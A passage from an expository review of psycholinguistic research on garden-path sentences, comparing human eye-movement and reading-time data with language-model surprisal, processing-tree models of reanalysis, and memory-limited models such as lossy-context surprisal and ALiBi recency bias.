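1. They land on *deserved* and rest there twice, for 220 and then 140 milliseconds.
2. They jump back to *showed* for 250 milliseconds.
3. They move forward to *file* for 210 milliseconds.
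4. They return to *deserved* for 180 milliseconds.
5. They move on to *further* for 240 milliseconds, and then to *investigation*.

Timkey and colleagues calculate four measures from a record like this one.

| Measure | What it records | *deserved* | *further* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward reading time | Time on the word during the first visit, if the eyes then move forward | none | 240 ms |
| Backward movement | Whether the eyes move backward after the first visit | yes | no |
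| Time before going back | Time on the word during the first visit, if the eyes then move backward | 360 ms | none |
| Go-past time | All the time from first landing on the word until the eyes get past it, if the first visit ended in a backward movement | 1,000 ms | none |

Over many readings, the second measure becomes a rate. None of the four measures depends on what the reader does after moving past the word, so they are suitable for comparison with surprisal, which depends only on the word and those before it.

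Reading researchers usually average first-visit times over all trials, whether the eyes then move forward or back. Timkey, Huang and colleagues explain why this can mislead in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing*, a 2025 preprint of the same study. People tend to spend less time on a word before jumping back from it, perhaps because they jump as soon as they notice a problem, before they finish processing the word. Suppose that in an easy sentence readers go back from a word 10% of the time, after 200 milliseconds, and otherwise go forward after 260. The average is 254 milliseconds. If in a harder sentence they go back 30% of the time, again after 200 milliseconds, and otherwise go forward after 270, the average is 249, so the harder sentence looks easier.

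Averaged in the usual way, reading times were 39 milliseconds shorter on the noun in object relatives ("who the kids followed") than on the noun in subject relatives, although readers jumped back far more often from the noun in object relatives. Most of this apparent advantage disappeared when Timkey and colleagues separated the trials by whether readers' eyes moved forward or back from the noun.

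### A good match for forward reading and a poor one for rereading

The predictions come from van Schijndel and Linzen's method, with a separate regression on the fillers for each measure. The main comparison used the model from each family that best predicted reading of the fillers, so no model could be chosen for doing well on garden paths.

The table shows garden-path effects averaged across MV/RR, NP/S and NP/Z sentences, with 95% ranges in brackets. The last column gives the closest prediction from any of the selected models.

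| Measure | Word | Readers | Closest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward reading time | Disambiguating | +17 ms (6 to 27) | +12 ms (GPT-2) |
| Forward reading time | Next | +16 ms (6 to 26) | +12 ms (GPT-2) |
| Rate of backward movements | Disambiguating | +92% (69 to 118) | +8% (Pythia) |
| Rate of backward movements | Next | +102% (79 to 126) | +21% (GPT-2) |
| Go-past time | Disambiguating | +313 ms (218 to 406) | +29 ms (RNNG) |
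| Go-past time | Next | +584 ms (441 to 712) | +29 ms (LSTM) |

When readers keep reading forward, the slowdown is small and surprisal predicts most of it. But the ambiguity also roughly doubles how often they go back to earlier words, and surprisal predicts very little of that increase. Once they have gone back, they take over half a second longer to get past the next word than in the control, about twenty times the increase surprisal predicts. Three of the model families predicted a shorter go-past time at that word in the ambiguous sentence.

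Surprisal also underpredicts how long people spend on a word just before they look back. That time rose by 51 milliseconds, while the largest predicted increase was 6 milliseconds. So on trials where people reread, the shortfall begins before the rereading does.

The models often predicted a larger effect on forward reading than on go-past time, the opposite of what people showed. So surprisal's success on forward reading isn't just a matter of it always predicting small effects and the effect there being small. The models predicted this pattern because surprisal is also more useful for predicting forward reading in ordinary text. For the fillers, the preprint compares how much surprisal improved predictions with the most that any single difficulty score per word could have improved them, which the researchers estimated by using half the readers to predict the other half. Surprisal achieved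 25% of the possible improvement for forward reading time, 24% for time before going back, 14% for backward movements and only 9% for go-past time, so even in easy prose, most of what makes people reread a particular word has little to do with its surprisal.

The match in forward reading has one clear exception. On the word after the disambiguating word in MV/RR sentences, forward reading time rose by 33 milliseconds (range 19 to 48), three times the 11 that GPT-2 predicted. The way forward reading is measured may partly explain the gap. In the example above, *further* gets a forward reading time even though the reader had just gone back from *deserved* and reread part of the sentence. Forward reading time on the next word therefore includes some trials in which the reader has already had difficulty, and any lingering confusion would increase it. This is less of a problem at the disambiguating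 word itself, where surprisal did not underpredict forward reading time in this way.

### Relative clauses and agreement errors

Object relatives are a useful comparison because they are hard to read but aren't classic garden paths. In "the bus driver who the kids followed", surprisal theory predicts difficulty at *the*, while memory-based theories predict it at *followed*. In self-paced reading, people slowed down at the verb, though spillover from earlier words made that hard to interpret.

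Surprisal theory predicts that the difficulty starts early, and the eye movements fit that timing rather better. Forward reading time at *the* was 17 milliseconds longer in object relatives than in subject relatives, and GPT-2 predicted a difference of 14 milliseconds. In object relatives, readers also went back 109% more often from *the* and 154% more often from the noun, but 23% less often from the verb.

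The models again get the size of the effect wrong for backward movements, predicting increases of at most 36% at *the* and 24% at the noun. Go-past time gives a weaker contrast here than in garden paths. At the noun, it was 102 milliseconds longer in object relatives (range 23 to 180), and one LSTM's prediction of 37 milliseconds falls within that range. At *the*, however, every model predicted an effect in the wrong direction.

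Surprisal may help to explain why people look back after agreement errors such as "the schedules deserves further inspection", but it doesn't explain how long they then spend rereading. According to the preprint, readers went back from the incorrect verb 50% more often than from the correct one, with a range of 24% to 79%. GPT-2 predicted 29%, a far better match than for any average over the garden paths. Timkey and colleagues suggest that agreement errors may trigger backward movements in a different way that depends more on how unexpected the word is. However, go-past time rose by 272 milliseconds, while the largest prediction was 26.

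### Could very surprising words cost more per bit?

These predictions all assume that each bit of surprisal adds the same amount of time. GPT-2 assigns high surprisals, between 12 and 20 bits, to the disambiguating words in the ambiguous sentences. If each bit added more time when surprisal was high, a modest difference in surprisal could produce a long delay.

Researchers have not settled whether reading time rises linearly with surprisal. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) lists three large studies that found a linear relation, including those by Smith and Levy and by Shain and colleagues. It also cites evidence that reading time rises faster or slower than linearly, and a 2023 study by Xu and colleagues in which the shape of the relation depended on the language model.

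The best-developed case for a cost that rises faster than a straight line comes from Hoover, Sonderegger and colleagues (2023), in *The Plausibility of Sampling as an Algorithmic Theory of Sentence Processing*. They start from the question of what procedure could make unlikely words slow. One candidate is guessing. Suppose a reader keeps guessing how the sentence continues, making likely guesses more often than unlikely ones, until a guess fits the word on the page. If that word has probability p, the average number of guesses is

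1 / p = 2^surprisal

A procedure that guesses words until one matches takes 16 guesses on average for a word with 4 bits of surprisal, and 256 for a word with 8 bits. More efficient versions can need fewer guesses, but Hoover and colleagues show that simple ones take disproportionately longer as surprisal rises, and that their running times become more variable. They found both patterns in reading times when they used better language models to estimate surprisal.

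A steeper curve would make surprisal theory predict larger effects, but Timkey and colleagues devised a test that doesn't depend on the curve's shape. They sorted the ambiguous garden-path sentences into four equal groups by the surprisal of the disambiguating word, then matched each group with filler words in the same surprisal range and at about the same position in the sentence. If reading time depends only on surprisal, the two sets of words should take equally long to read. A word's surprisal affects backward eye movements and go-past time mainly on the next word, so for those measures they compared the words that came next.

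In the 12-to-15-bit group, go-past time averaged 802 milliseconds in the fillers and 1,840 in the garden paths. A curve predicts one reading time for each level of surprisal, so it cannot fit both averages. The gap between fillers and garden paths appeared at every level of surprisal and was largest in the measures that involve going back. Differences in word length and frequency did not explain the gap, and the other model families gave similar results.

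This is a stronger argument than the usual one that the predictions are too small, because it doesn't require estimating the effect of each bit of surprisal. But it still depends on the language models' probabilities. If *deserved* is much more surprising to people than GPT-2's probabilities imply, but the filler words are not, the comparison has matched words that are not equally surprising to people. The test therefore rules out a curved relation between the models' surprisal and eye movements, but not the possibility that a different set of probabilities would work.

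### Why 25 bits is not enough

Timkey and colleagues also calculated how much surprisal the rereading effect would require if every bit cost the same. They took the most generous cost for go-past time that their data allowed, 12.4 milliseconds per bit. This is the upper end of the range for the RNNG, the model with the highest estimate. They then asked what it would take to reach just the lower end of the human range at the word after the disambiguating word:

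419 ms ÷ 12.4 ms per bit ≈ 34 bits

The paper gives that lower end as 419 milliseconds in this passage but as 441 in its results. An effect of 441 milliseconds would require a surprisal difference of about 36 bits, and the average effect of 584 milliseconds would require about 47. Even a difference of 34 bits means that the word must be 17 billion times less probable in the ambiguous sentence than in its control.

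The highest surprisal the RNNG gave to any word in the experimental sentences was 25 bits. Even if the disambiguating word had that surprisal in the ambiguous sentence and were completely certain in the control, the predicted effect would be

25 bits × 12.4 ms per bit = 310 ms

which falls below both versions of the lower end. The inconsistency in the paper therefore makes no difference to its conclusion.

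The calculation is also rough because it counts only the effect of a word's own surprisal, which the preprint shows is 12.4 milliseconds. Much of the effect on go-past time appears on the following word, and a fair estimate would include both. But the 29-millisecond predictions in the table come from the full regressions, which do include the previous word's surprisal, so this omission cannot explain the poor fit.

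The 25-bit maximum comes from a particular language model's probabilities, so it doesn't measure how surprised people are. A reader who had completely given up on the correct parse could in principle be far more surprised. Timkey and colleagues think miscalibrated probabilities are an unlikely explanation for the failure on rereading, because the same models do well on forward reading and all 409 sets of estimates fail on rereading in much the same way. Their larger models predicted smaller garden-path effects, so better next-word prediction doesn't seem to help.

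### Where readers look when they go back

If people reread to repair a misreading, they should look back at the words they misread. Frazier and Rayner reported this pattern in 1982, but they tested only sixteen students, and researchers have argued about it since. The main alternative is that readers look back to give themselves time to think before taking in new words, in which case it hardly matters where their eyes land.

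The preprint of the eye-tracking study tested this with sentences such as "The hiker found the dog was an excellent companion". When readers turned back at or just after *was*, the researchers counted how often those readers looked at the noun *hiker*, the verb *found*, and the word immediately before the one where they turned back. Readers who only need more time before reading on should prefer the nearest word, since it takes the least effort to reach, while readers who are repairing the parse should look at *found*, because *the dog* turned out not to be its object.

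Readers did look most often at the nearest word, but ambiguity increased looks at the verb proportionally more than looks at the noun or the nearest word, as the repair view predicts. Timkey and colleagues call this pattern "partially selective", which seems right, because readers often make the easy jump to the nearest word but also seek out the source of the trouble more than they would by chance. This analysis is not in the main text of the journal version, so it carries somewhat less weight than the main results.

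*Readers make targeted regressions to plausible errors* (Clark, Levy and Gibson, 2026) gives cleaner evidence that people look for the likely mistake, although the mistakes it tests are not grammatical ones. "Regressions" are backward eye movements. In the experiment, 200 people read sentences like "The boy licked the big round ball into the net", where *licked* looks like a slip for *kicked*. The researchers compared this with "The boy licked the big round lollipop with delight", which is identical through *round*. The surprisal of *licked* is the same in both sentences, so it can't explain why readers would return to that word in one and not the other.

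Participants read blurred text and moved a mouse to bring a small area into focus, a cheap substitute for eye tracking. They went back more often after the odd ending, and they returned to *licked* more than to any other part of the sentence. They also returned more often to *read* in "The boy read the big round ball into the net", where no similar-looking word would fix the problem. The increase was larger for *licked* (0.37 versus 0.28 in log-odds), but the ranges overlap. When changing one earlier word would not fix the sentence ("kicked the big round breath after the run"), people still went back. They did not return to the verb more often than usual, but they spent somewhat longer rereading it.

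Clark and colleagues also found that the odd ending made people more likely to go back, but did not make them spend longer on those words. They contrast this with self-paced reading, where people can't go back and the same sort of trouble shows up as a delay on the spillover words. That would help to explain why the self-paced garden-path effects are so much larger than the forward-reading effects in Timkey and colleagues' data, since readers who can't look back may have to work out the sentence while they pause. However, Clark and colleagues' participants had to say after every sentence whether they had noticed an error, which probably encouraged them to look for one.

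Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) explain backward movements differently. In ordinary text, they found that people tend to jump between words that predict each other, such as *dog* and *bone*, and took this as a sign that readers go back to refresh their memory of related words. But Clark and colleagues found more returns to *licked* from *ball* than from *lollipop*, although *licked* and *lollipop* go together much better. Both findings could be true. Errors are rare in published text, so readers could go back mostly to refresh their memory there, and to repair the sentence when it stops making sense.

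Readers may look back without understanding the sentence any better. In *Retracing the garden-path* (2024), Christianson, Dempsey and colleagues found that people often misunderstood garden-path sentences and that rereading didn't improve their comprehension. They argue for "nonselective rereading and no reanalysis". Paape and Vasishth (2022) let people step backward and forward through a sentence with key presses, and concluded that people deliberately reread to confirm their first impression, not to revise it. Timkey and colleagues reply that a wrong answer to a comprehension question doesn't show that the reader never tried to repair the parse, since the attempt may have failed. That is a reasonable defence, but it makes the repair view harder to test, because if successful and failed repairs both count as support, almost the only evidence left is where people look.

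### Recognising words and fitting them together

Models of eye movements separated difficulty in recognising a word from difficulty in fitting it into the sentence before anyone compared the two with neural language models. In E-Z Reader, a model that Reichle, Rayner and Pollatsek described in 2003, recognising words moves the eyes forward. The eyes prepare to leave a word after the first of two stages of recognition, and the reader fits the word into the sentence a little later. In a 2009 version, this later step affects the eyes only when it fails, and the failure can stop them or send them back. Predictable words are easier to recognise, so predictability mainly affects forward reading.

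*Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior* (2026) presents a newer model that arrives at a similar arrangement in a different way. It treats each eye movement as a trade-off between better understanding and the time and effort required, given limited vision and memory. Going back is worthwhile when a word disrupts the reader's understanding of the sentence, so difficult words trigger more backward movements. Neither model relies on surprisal to explain everything that happens after a garden path.

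Timkey and colleagues offer two interpretations of their results. In the first, which closely follows E-Z Reader, surprisal measures the difficulty of recognising a word, and fitting the word into the sentence is a separate process that affects eye movements only when it fails. In the second, surprisal also measures the difficulty of fitting words together when this succeeds, but not the difficulty caused by failure. The second is more favourable to surprisal theory, because it keeps belief updating as the explanation of ordinary sentence comprehension and adds repair only for failures. Timkey and colleagues favoured the first in their preprint but leave the choice open in the journal version, which is sensible because both interpretations predict the same split between forward reading and rereading.

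Brain recordings fit either interpretation. Metzner and colleagues reported in 2017 that odd words at the end of a sentence produced an N400 whether or not the reader went back. The N400 is a brain response that tends to be larger for unexpected words. They also found a large P600, but only when the reader went back. Researchers have linked this later response to noticing errors or to difficulty fitting a word into its context.

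The finding that surprisal predicts forward reading is less secure than the finding about what it misses. The human effect at the disambiguating word could be from 6 to 27 milliseconds, so a prediction half as large as GPT-2's would also have fallen within that range. A formal comparison moderately to strongly supported the view that surprisal is sufficient to explain forward reading, but only for averages over many sentences. The estimates for individual sentences were too uncertain to show whether surprisal predicts which ones slow readers more. Self-paced reading could answer that question with 2,000 participants, but Timkey and colleagues think eye tracking would need many times more people than they had. All the readers and sentences were also English.

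Forward reading also may not show that the models' probabilities are about right, because readers' own behavior determines whether a trial counts as forward or backward. Those who kept going may still have considered the correct parse possible when they reached *deserved*, while those who went back may have ruled it out. A language model could then match the first group's expectations and be badly wrong about the second group's.

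## Is the extra cost paid on every reading or only on some?

Readers who turn back seem to have a different kind of trouble from those who read on, and an average slowdown hides that difference. Suppose readers spend about 400 milliseconds on a word in the control sentence and an average of 600 in the garden-path sentence. That average could arise because nearly every reading takes about 600, or because 60 readings in 100 still take 400 and the other 40 take 900. The first pattern would suggest that an unlikely word slows nearly every reading, while the second would suggest that readers sometimes misanalyze the sentence and then have to repair their analysis.

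The spread of reading times can help show whether garden-path sentences slow every reading or only some. A slowdown on every reading shifts all the times upward, including the fastest, whereas an occasional large slowdown leaves the fast times almost unchanged and adds some very slow ones. Kuan-Jung Huang and Brian Dillon argued for the occasional slowdown in a 2023 conference talk, *An infrequent, large cost underlies garden path effects*. The SAP data are at least consistent with this view, since reducing the influence of very slow responses cut the estimated garden-path effects by almost half. Timkey and colleagues likewise call the severe difficulty in their eye-tracking data "intermittent".

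Repair theories gave little indication of how large or how frequent the extra difficulty should be. Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen complained in *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* that it was often unclear how to get numerical predictions from these theories, so nobody could tell whether surprisal's failures were evidence for repair.

### A tree of possible readings

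Paape and Vasishth (2022), in *Estimating the True Cost of Garden Pathing*, aimed to estimate the difficulty of repairing a wrong parse separately from the difficulty of reading an unexpected word. They argued that averages underestimate the difficulty a garden path causes, because they include readings in which the person wasn't paying attention or never adopted the wrong parse. Paape, Linzen and Vasishth (2026) extended the approach to several reading tasks in *Deconstructing sentence disambiguation by joint latent modeling of reading paradigms*.

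Their model is a multinomial processing tree, which treats each response as the end of one of several routes and assigns a probability to each branch at a fork. The Psychonomic Society's *Stitching time onto a tree* illustrates the method with a memory test. A person can correctly call a word "old" by remembering it, with probability d, or, if they don't remember it, by guessing "old" with probability g. The chance of a correct answer is d + (1 − d) × g. Researchers estimate d and g from many answers because they cannot observe either directly.

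Paape and colleagues use the sentence "While the team trained the striker wondered whether the damage would heal", followed by the question "Did the team train the striker?" Their tree has these forks:

1. **Attention.** The person reads attentively or skims. Someone who skims guesses the answer.
2. **Being misled.** An attentive reader adopts the wrong parse or avoids it. Readers can also go wrong in the control, though less often.
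3. **Rereading or silent repair.** A misled reader either goes back to earlier words or tries to fix the parse mentally without going back. Ordinary self-paced reading and the Maze allow only silent repair.
4. **Postponement.** Silent repair happens at the disambiguating word or waits until the spillover words.
5. **Success.** The repair works or fails.
6. **Inference.** Even someone who ends up with the right parse may answer "yes", because it is plausible that the team trained the striker.

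Readers may also go back for reasons unrelated to the ambiguity, such as pressing a key by mistake. In the 2026 version, every misled reader attempts a repair. In an earlier version, some readers could reject the sentence without trying to repair it, but Paape and colleagues removed this option because it did not improve the fit.

Each route also has its own distribution of reading times. Attention slows reading slightly, being misled adds a further delay, and silent repair adds another. The statistical fit uses reading times, rereading and answers together. For example, a long pause followed by a correct answer is evidence of a successful silent repair, although no single reading shows for certain which route the person took.

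### How large each cost is, and how often readers pay it

Paape and colleagues pooled six existing datasets. The largest is the SAP benchmark, with 2,000 readers. The others are an eye-tracking experiment with 120 readers, a Maze experiment with 60, and three experiments with 100 readers each. One of these three used ordinary self-paced reading, and the other two let readers step back to earlier words with a key press. The eye-tracking and Maze data cover only NP/Z sentences, while the other four datasets also include MV/RR sentences.

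The table gives the 95% ranges for the main estimates.

| Estimate | Range |
|---|---|
| Chance of reading attentively | 0.90 to 0.92 |
| Chance of being misled in the control | 0.18 to 0.20 |
| Increase in that chance when the sentence is ambiguous | 0.42 to 0.55 |
| Cost of being misled | 11 to 18 ms |
| Further cost of silent repair | 441 to 494 ms |
| Chance of postponing silent repair to the spillover words | 0.65 to 0.70 |
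| Chance that silent repair succeeds | 0.40 to 0.43 |
| Chance that repair by rereading succeeds | 0.67 to 0.74 |
| Chance of answering "yes" by inference | 0.23 to 0.37 |

By these figures, the large extra difficulty occurs on only some readings, but it is not rare. Attentive readers are misled in about two thirds of ambiguous sentences. When they cannot go back, they attempt a silent repair in about 61% of all ambiguous readings (0.91 × 0.67), compared with about 17% in the controls.

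A rough calculation shows how this produces a large average. It takes values near the middle of each range and assumes that nobody can reread. Both versions of the sentence include some misled readers, so only the increase matters:

0.91 × 0.48 × (15 + 467) ms ≈ 210 ms

This is an illustration, not a prediction from the fitted model, which adds delays on a logarithmic scale and lets them differ between people and sentences. Because readers postpone about two thirds of silent repairs, roughly 70 of the 210 milliseconds fall on the disambiguating word and 140 on the spillover. In the SAP data, readers slowed by 150 milliseconds on the first spillover word in NP/Z sentences and by 202 in MV/RR sentences.

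Without the repair time, the same calculation gives 0.91 × 0.48 × 15, or about 7 milliseconds. GPT-2's surprisal predicted a slowdown of 7.1 milliseconds for MV/RR sentences on the first spillover word. These rough figures could agree by chance, but they suggest that surprisal accounts for the small slowdown from meeting an unexpected word and repair accounts for nearly all the rest.

The tree can also explain why wrong answers are an imperfect sign of misreading. With the same middle values, and again no rereading, four routes lead to an incorrect "yes" after an ambiguous sentence:

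| Route | Calculation | Share of readings |
|---|---|---|
| Skims and guesses | 0.09 × 0.5 | 4.5% |
| Is never misled, but infers "yes" | 0.91 × 0.33 × 0.30 | 9.0% |
| Is misled, and repair fails | 0.91 × 0.67 × 0.58 | 35.4% |
| Is misled, repairs the parse, but infers "yes" | 0.91 × 0.67 × 0.42 × 0.30 | 7.7% |

About 57% of the answers would be wrong, but more than a third of those wrong answers would come from people who guessed or who parsed the sentence correctly.

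How often readers are misled is less certain than the narrow ranges suggest. Paape and Vasishth (2022) found that NP/Z sentences misled readers nearly every time and reduced relatives (MV/RR) less often. In the 2026 model the order is reversed, and ambiguity raises the chance of being misled by 0.11 to 0.20 more in MV/RR than in NP/Z. Differences between the test sentences may explain the reversal. In the earlier study, the controls for reduced relatives relied on meaning to remove the ambiguity, as in "the package sent by the governor", which did not always work. Most of the newer data come from the SAP benchmark, whose controls add "who was".

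The model's silent repair time also fits poorly with the forward reading times in Timkey and colleagues' eye-tracking study. Readers who moved forward slowed by a total of only 33 milliseconds across the disambiguating word and the next. If a silent repair takes 467 milliseconds, an increase of only about 7 percentage points in silent repairs would account for that whole slowdown. Yet in the tree, the probability that a misled reader goes back is only 0.19 to 0.31, so most repair silently. Paape and colleagues assume that people go back more often in eye tracking than when they have to press a key, but nearly all misled readers would have to go back for the two results to agree. More likely, silent repair takes less time, or happens less often, when the earlier words are still visible. The model, however, uses the same silent repair time for all four tasks.

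### The comparison with surprisal

Paape and colleagues compared the tree with a regression based on surprisal from the smallest GPT-2. They used cross-validation, fitting each model to part of the data and measuring the probability it assigned to the rest. The score is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities (strictly, probability densities, since reading times are continuous). A model gains log(2), or about 0.7 points, over another when it assigns an outcome twice the probability, and small advantages add up over thousands of readings.

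| Model | Gain over the null model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 surprisal | 2,191 | 67 |
| Tree | 9,114 | 152 |
| Tree and surprisal | 9,453 | 154 |

The tree beats surprisal by more than 6,900 points. Adding surprisal to the tree gains another 339 points, about 15% of what surprisal gains by itself, so the tree already captures most of what surprisal can predict here. The tree's advantage comes mainly from readings in which the person spent a long time at the disambiguating word or went back, which is where a difficult repair should show up.

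Paape and colleagues estimated the effect of each bit of surprisal from the garden-path data, whereas the earlier tests estimated it from filler sentences. They estimated separate effects for reading times, rereading and answers, and allowed the effects to vary between readers. A misleadingly low estimate from filler sentences therefore cannot explain why the surprisal regression did worse.

The tree's many extra parameters do not by themselves make the comparison unfair, because cross-validation penalises parameters that only fit noise in one part of the data and so worsen predictions for the rest. The result also does not seem to depend on the choice of GPT-2. In *Context ameliorates but does not eliminate garden-pathing*, a 2025 preprint, Paape and Vasishth tested 319 people who could step backward through the text. A processing tree again predicted garden-path effects better than surprisal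 from several language models.

A more serious problem is that the researchers label the ambiguous sentences for the tree, while in the surprisal regression only GPT-2's probabilities distinguish them. The tree also allows several kinds of reading, each with its own distribution of times, while the regression allows only one, so the models in the headline comparison differ in both respects.

Paape, Linzen and Vasishth help to separate them in *Modeling latent processes during garden-pathing with data from a large benchmark study*, where they fitted an earlier version of the model to the SAP data. The tree predicted new data better than a simple model of the average for each condition. That simple model also distinguished ambiguous sentences from controls, so the tree's success depends partly on allowing different kinds of reading. The team then compared two trees, and the one that used labels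 for ambiguity and sentence type to set the probabilities at the forks performed better than the one that used only surprisal. This is a better test of surprisal because both trees allow large, occasional delays for repair, but it still favours the labels because they come from people who already know where the garden paths are.

An increase of one standard deviation in surprisal raised the chance of being misled by about 3%, a small effect compared with that of ambiguity. But surprisal is higher in the ambiguous sentences, so some of the effect attributed to ambiguity may be due to surprisal. Timkey and colleagues suggest a different connection, in which a sudden spike in surprisal signals that parsing has failed and triggers the repair. If so, surprisal could predict when repair starts without being proportional to how long it takes.

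Cross-validation cannot show that the slow readings are repairs. Paape and colleagues' method approximates leaving out one observation at a time, so the model has usually been fitted to other readings by the same person and of the same sentence. A good score therefore doesn't show that the tree would work for a new type of garden path, let alone for ordinary text. The names of the routes are also assumptions. In the tree, skimming is slightly faster than attentive reading, and there is no separate route for readers who stop because they are distracted. The model may count some of those pauses as silent repairs, which could help explain why it classes readers as misled in nearly a fifth of the controls.

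Some of the tree's predictions are wrong as well. For NP/Z sentences in the eye-tracking experiment, it predicts too many correct interpretations after rereading and too few misinterpretations without rereading. The paper attributes this mismatch to the SAP study, but readers in that study could not reread. A weaker form of the mismatch appears in one of the key-press experiments. These mismatches make the estimate that rereading succeeds about 70% of the time less reliable, especially as Christianson and colleagues found that rereading did not improve comprehension. In the Maze data, which include no comprehension answers, the tree implies slightly more misreadings of the controls than of the garden-path sentences. Paape and colleagues suspect they were wrong to assume as much postponement in the Maze as in self-paced reading, an assumption that could make quick responses after the disambiguating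 word look like inattention.

Even a genuinely intermittent cost would not rule out every single-stage account. The guessing procedures that Hoover and colleagues studied take more variable amounts of time as surprisal rises, so they too produce occasional long delays. Readers may also differ in their expectations. Suppose half of them give the disambiguating word a probability of 0.1, while the other half have all but discarded the correct parse and give it 10⁻⁴⁰. The average probability is 0.05, which corresponds to 4.3 bits. The average surprisal across readers, however, is

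(3.3 + 132.9) / 2 ≈ 68 bits

A language model that matched the average probability perfectly would still miss most of the difficulty, because that average combines two very different groups, readers who kept the correct parse and readers who discarded it. Readers who discarded it would also have to find it again, and surprisal theory does not describe how they do that.

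## Does limiting a model's size, memory or number of parses close the gap?

The word *remained* should have a far higher surprisal for a reader who has discarded the correct parse than for a language model that still gives that parse a probability of a few percent. Surprisal theory could therefore be right, and the shortfall could arise because the models predict too well to stand in for people. Oh and Linzen (2025) make the general case for this view in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*. If they are right, a model with human limits should give the disambiguating word a much higher surprisal, and surprisal theory would not need a repair process.

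They point to two advantages that models have over readers. The first is long-term memory. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while the large language model Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. Such a model can easily complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with *Tupelo*, and many readers can't. The second is short-term memory. A transformer keeps a record of every earlier word in a long text, without any of it fading. When a passage appears twice, models give its words probabilities near one the second time, but people predict them less accurately than models do.

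Oh and Linzen suspect that this memory also lets a model maintain several parses of a garden-path sentence at once, and others have found signs of competing readings inside transformers. Researchers have tried limiting size, memory and the number of parses separately.

### Larger models fit ordinary reading worse

Until about 2020, models that predicted the next word better also predicted reading times better, but then the trend reversed. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2023) tested 17 transformers from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used self-paced reading times from 181 people who read short stories, and eye movements from ten people who read newspaper editorials. In every family and on both datasets, the smallest model fitted the reading data best and each larger one fitted worse.

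The errors were concentrated in particular words. Larger models assigned too high a probability to nouns, adjectives and especially names, so the predicted reading times for those words were too short. The regression compensated by predicting times that were too long for function words such as *could* and *and*.

The amount of training affects the fit, as does model size. A second study by the same pair found that the fit improves until a model has seen about two billion tokens and then declines. *Tupelo* suggests that this happens because early training teaches a model the common patterns of English, which readers also know, while later training adds facts and rare phrases that most readers don't know. Consistent with this, Oh and Linzen cite a study in which some training on biology and physics textbooks made a model better at predicting how people with that expertise read, but too much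 made it worse.

Larger models still predicted reading times less well after researchers removed the test passages from the training data, according to a 2025 experiment cited in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading* (2026), so exposure to those passages does not explain the decline. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports the same decline for fMRI recordings of brain activity. However, larger models predict the N400 better.

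Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that ordinary reading times mostly reflect very simple statistics, such as how often a word follows the one before it. They point out that readers usually leave a word within 250 milliseconds and that the eyes need over 100 milliseconds to prepare a jump. The decision to move on therefore often comes while the brain is still working on the previous word, too early for a full analysis of the sentence to have much influence.

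They then followed three families of models through training and measured at each stage how closely surprisal matched these word-pair statistics and how closely it matched reading times. For the time readers spend on a word during their first visit, the two measures were correlated at between 0.967 and 0.993. Many properties of a model change together during training, so this correlation doesn't show that tracking word pairs causes the fit to reading times. The best neural models also predicted reading times slightly better than the raw word-pair counts did.

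None of this helps with garden paths, because in all three constructions the two words before *remained* are *the lamb* in both the ambiguous sentence and its control. A model limited to those two words would give *remained* the same surprisal in both sentences and predict no garden-path effect there. Michaelov and Levy limit their proposal to natural text, which writers do not build around points of difficulty.

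A model has to learn a good deal of grammar before a garden-path sentence can mislead it. Among the LSTMs that Futrell and colleagues tested, the one with the least training showed almost no garden-path effect in MV/RR sentences, and the one with a moderate amount showed the largest. Moderate limits may therefore increase the effect, and larger models did predict smaller garden-path effects in the eye-tracking study. But that study also included very small models and models saved early in training, and none came close to predicting how much people reread.

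### Weakening a model's memory

Futrell, Gibson and Levy proposed lossy-context surprisal in 2020. It keeps the surprisal formula but replaces the actual context with whatever the reader remembers of it:

lossy-context surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | what the reader remembers)

A perfect memory gives ordinary surprisal. A memory of only the last two words gives the surprisal of a model that counts three-word sequences (*Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like*, 2022). Hahn and colleagues (2022) modeled a memory between these extremes by erasing words at random, with probabilities that depended on each word's frequency and position. Oh and Linzen explain that very common words were the most likely to be erased because readers are least likely to retain them.

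This worked well for sentences with clauses nested inside clauses, such as "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt". People slow down sharply at the main verb, *ate*. Ordinary GPT-2 surprisal doesn't predict the size of this slowdown, but surprisal computed with the erasures predicted it accurately. So weakening a model's memory can fix at least one of surprisal's failures on difficult syntax.

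For garden paths, though, the same kind of forgetting could well make the fit worse. The controls differ from the ambiguous sentences only by "who was", "that" or a comma, and these words are the sort of common words that Hahn and colleagues' method erases. In the worked example from the start, *remained* had 7.6 bits of surprisal in the ambiguous sentence and 3.3 in the control. If readers forgot "who was" in a fifth of the controls, those controls would be as hard as the ambiguous sentence, and the average gap would shrink from 4.3 bits to 3.4. Readers might also mentally insert "who was" into the ambiguous sentence, which would make it easier and shrink the gap further.

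Other researchers have built forgetting into the transformer itself. When a transformer processes a token, its attention mechanism gives each earlier token a score for relevance, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes a weighted average of the information stored for those tokens. A recency bias lowers the scores of distant tokens. Clark, Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*, used a method called ALiBi, which subtracts an amount proportional to distance:

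biased score = relevance score − slope × distance

Because the weights depend exponentially on the scores, this produces exponential decay. Each attention head in a transformer layer computes its own weights, and ALiBi gives each head a different slope. With a slope of 1/4, a token ten places back keeps about 8% of the weight it would otherwise have relative to the current token, while with a slope of 1/256 it keeps 96%.

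Clark, Oh and Schuler tested small two-layer models trained on about two billion tokens, the amount that had previously given the best fit. They used the gain in log-likelihood to measure how much surprisal improved predictions of reading times in six datasets.

| Model | Gain from adding surprisal |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 2,149 |
| ALiBi added after training | 2,088 |
| ALiBi during training, best single slope | 2,288 |
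| ALiBi during training, mixed slopes | 2,553 |

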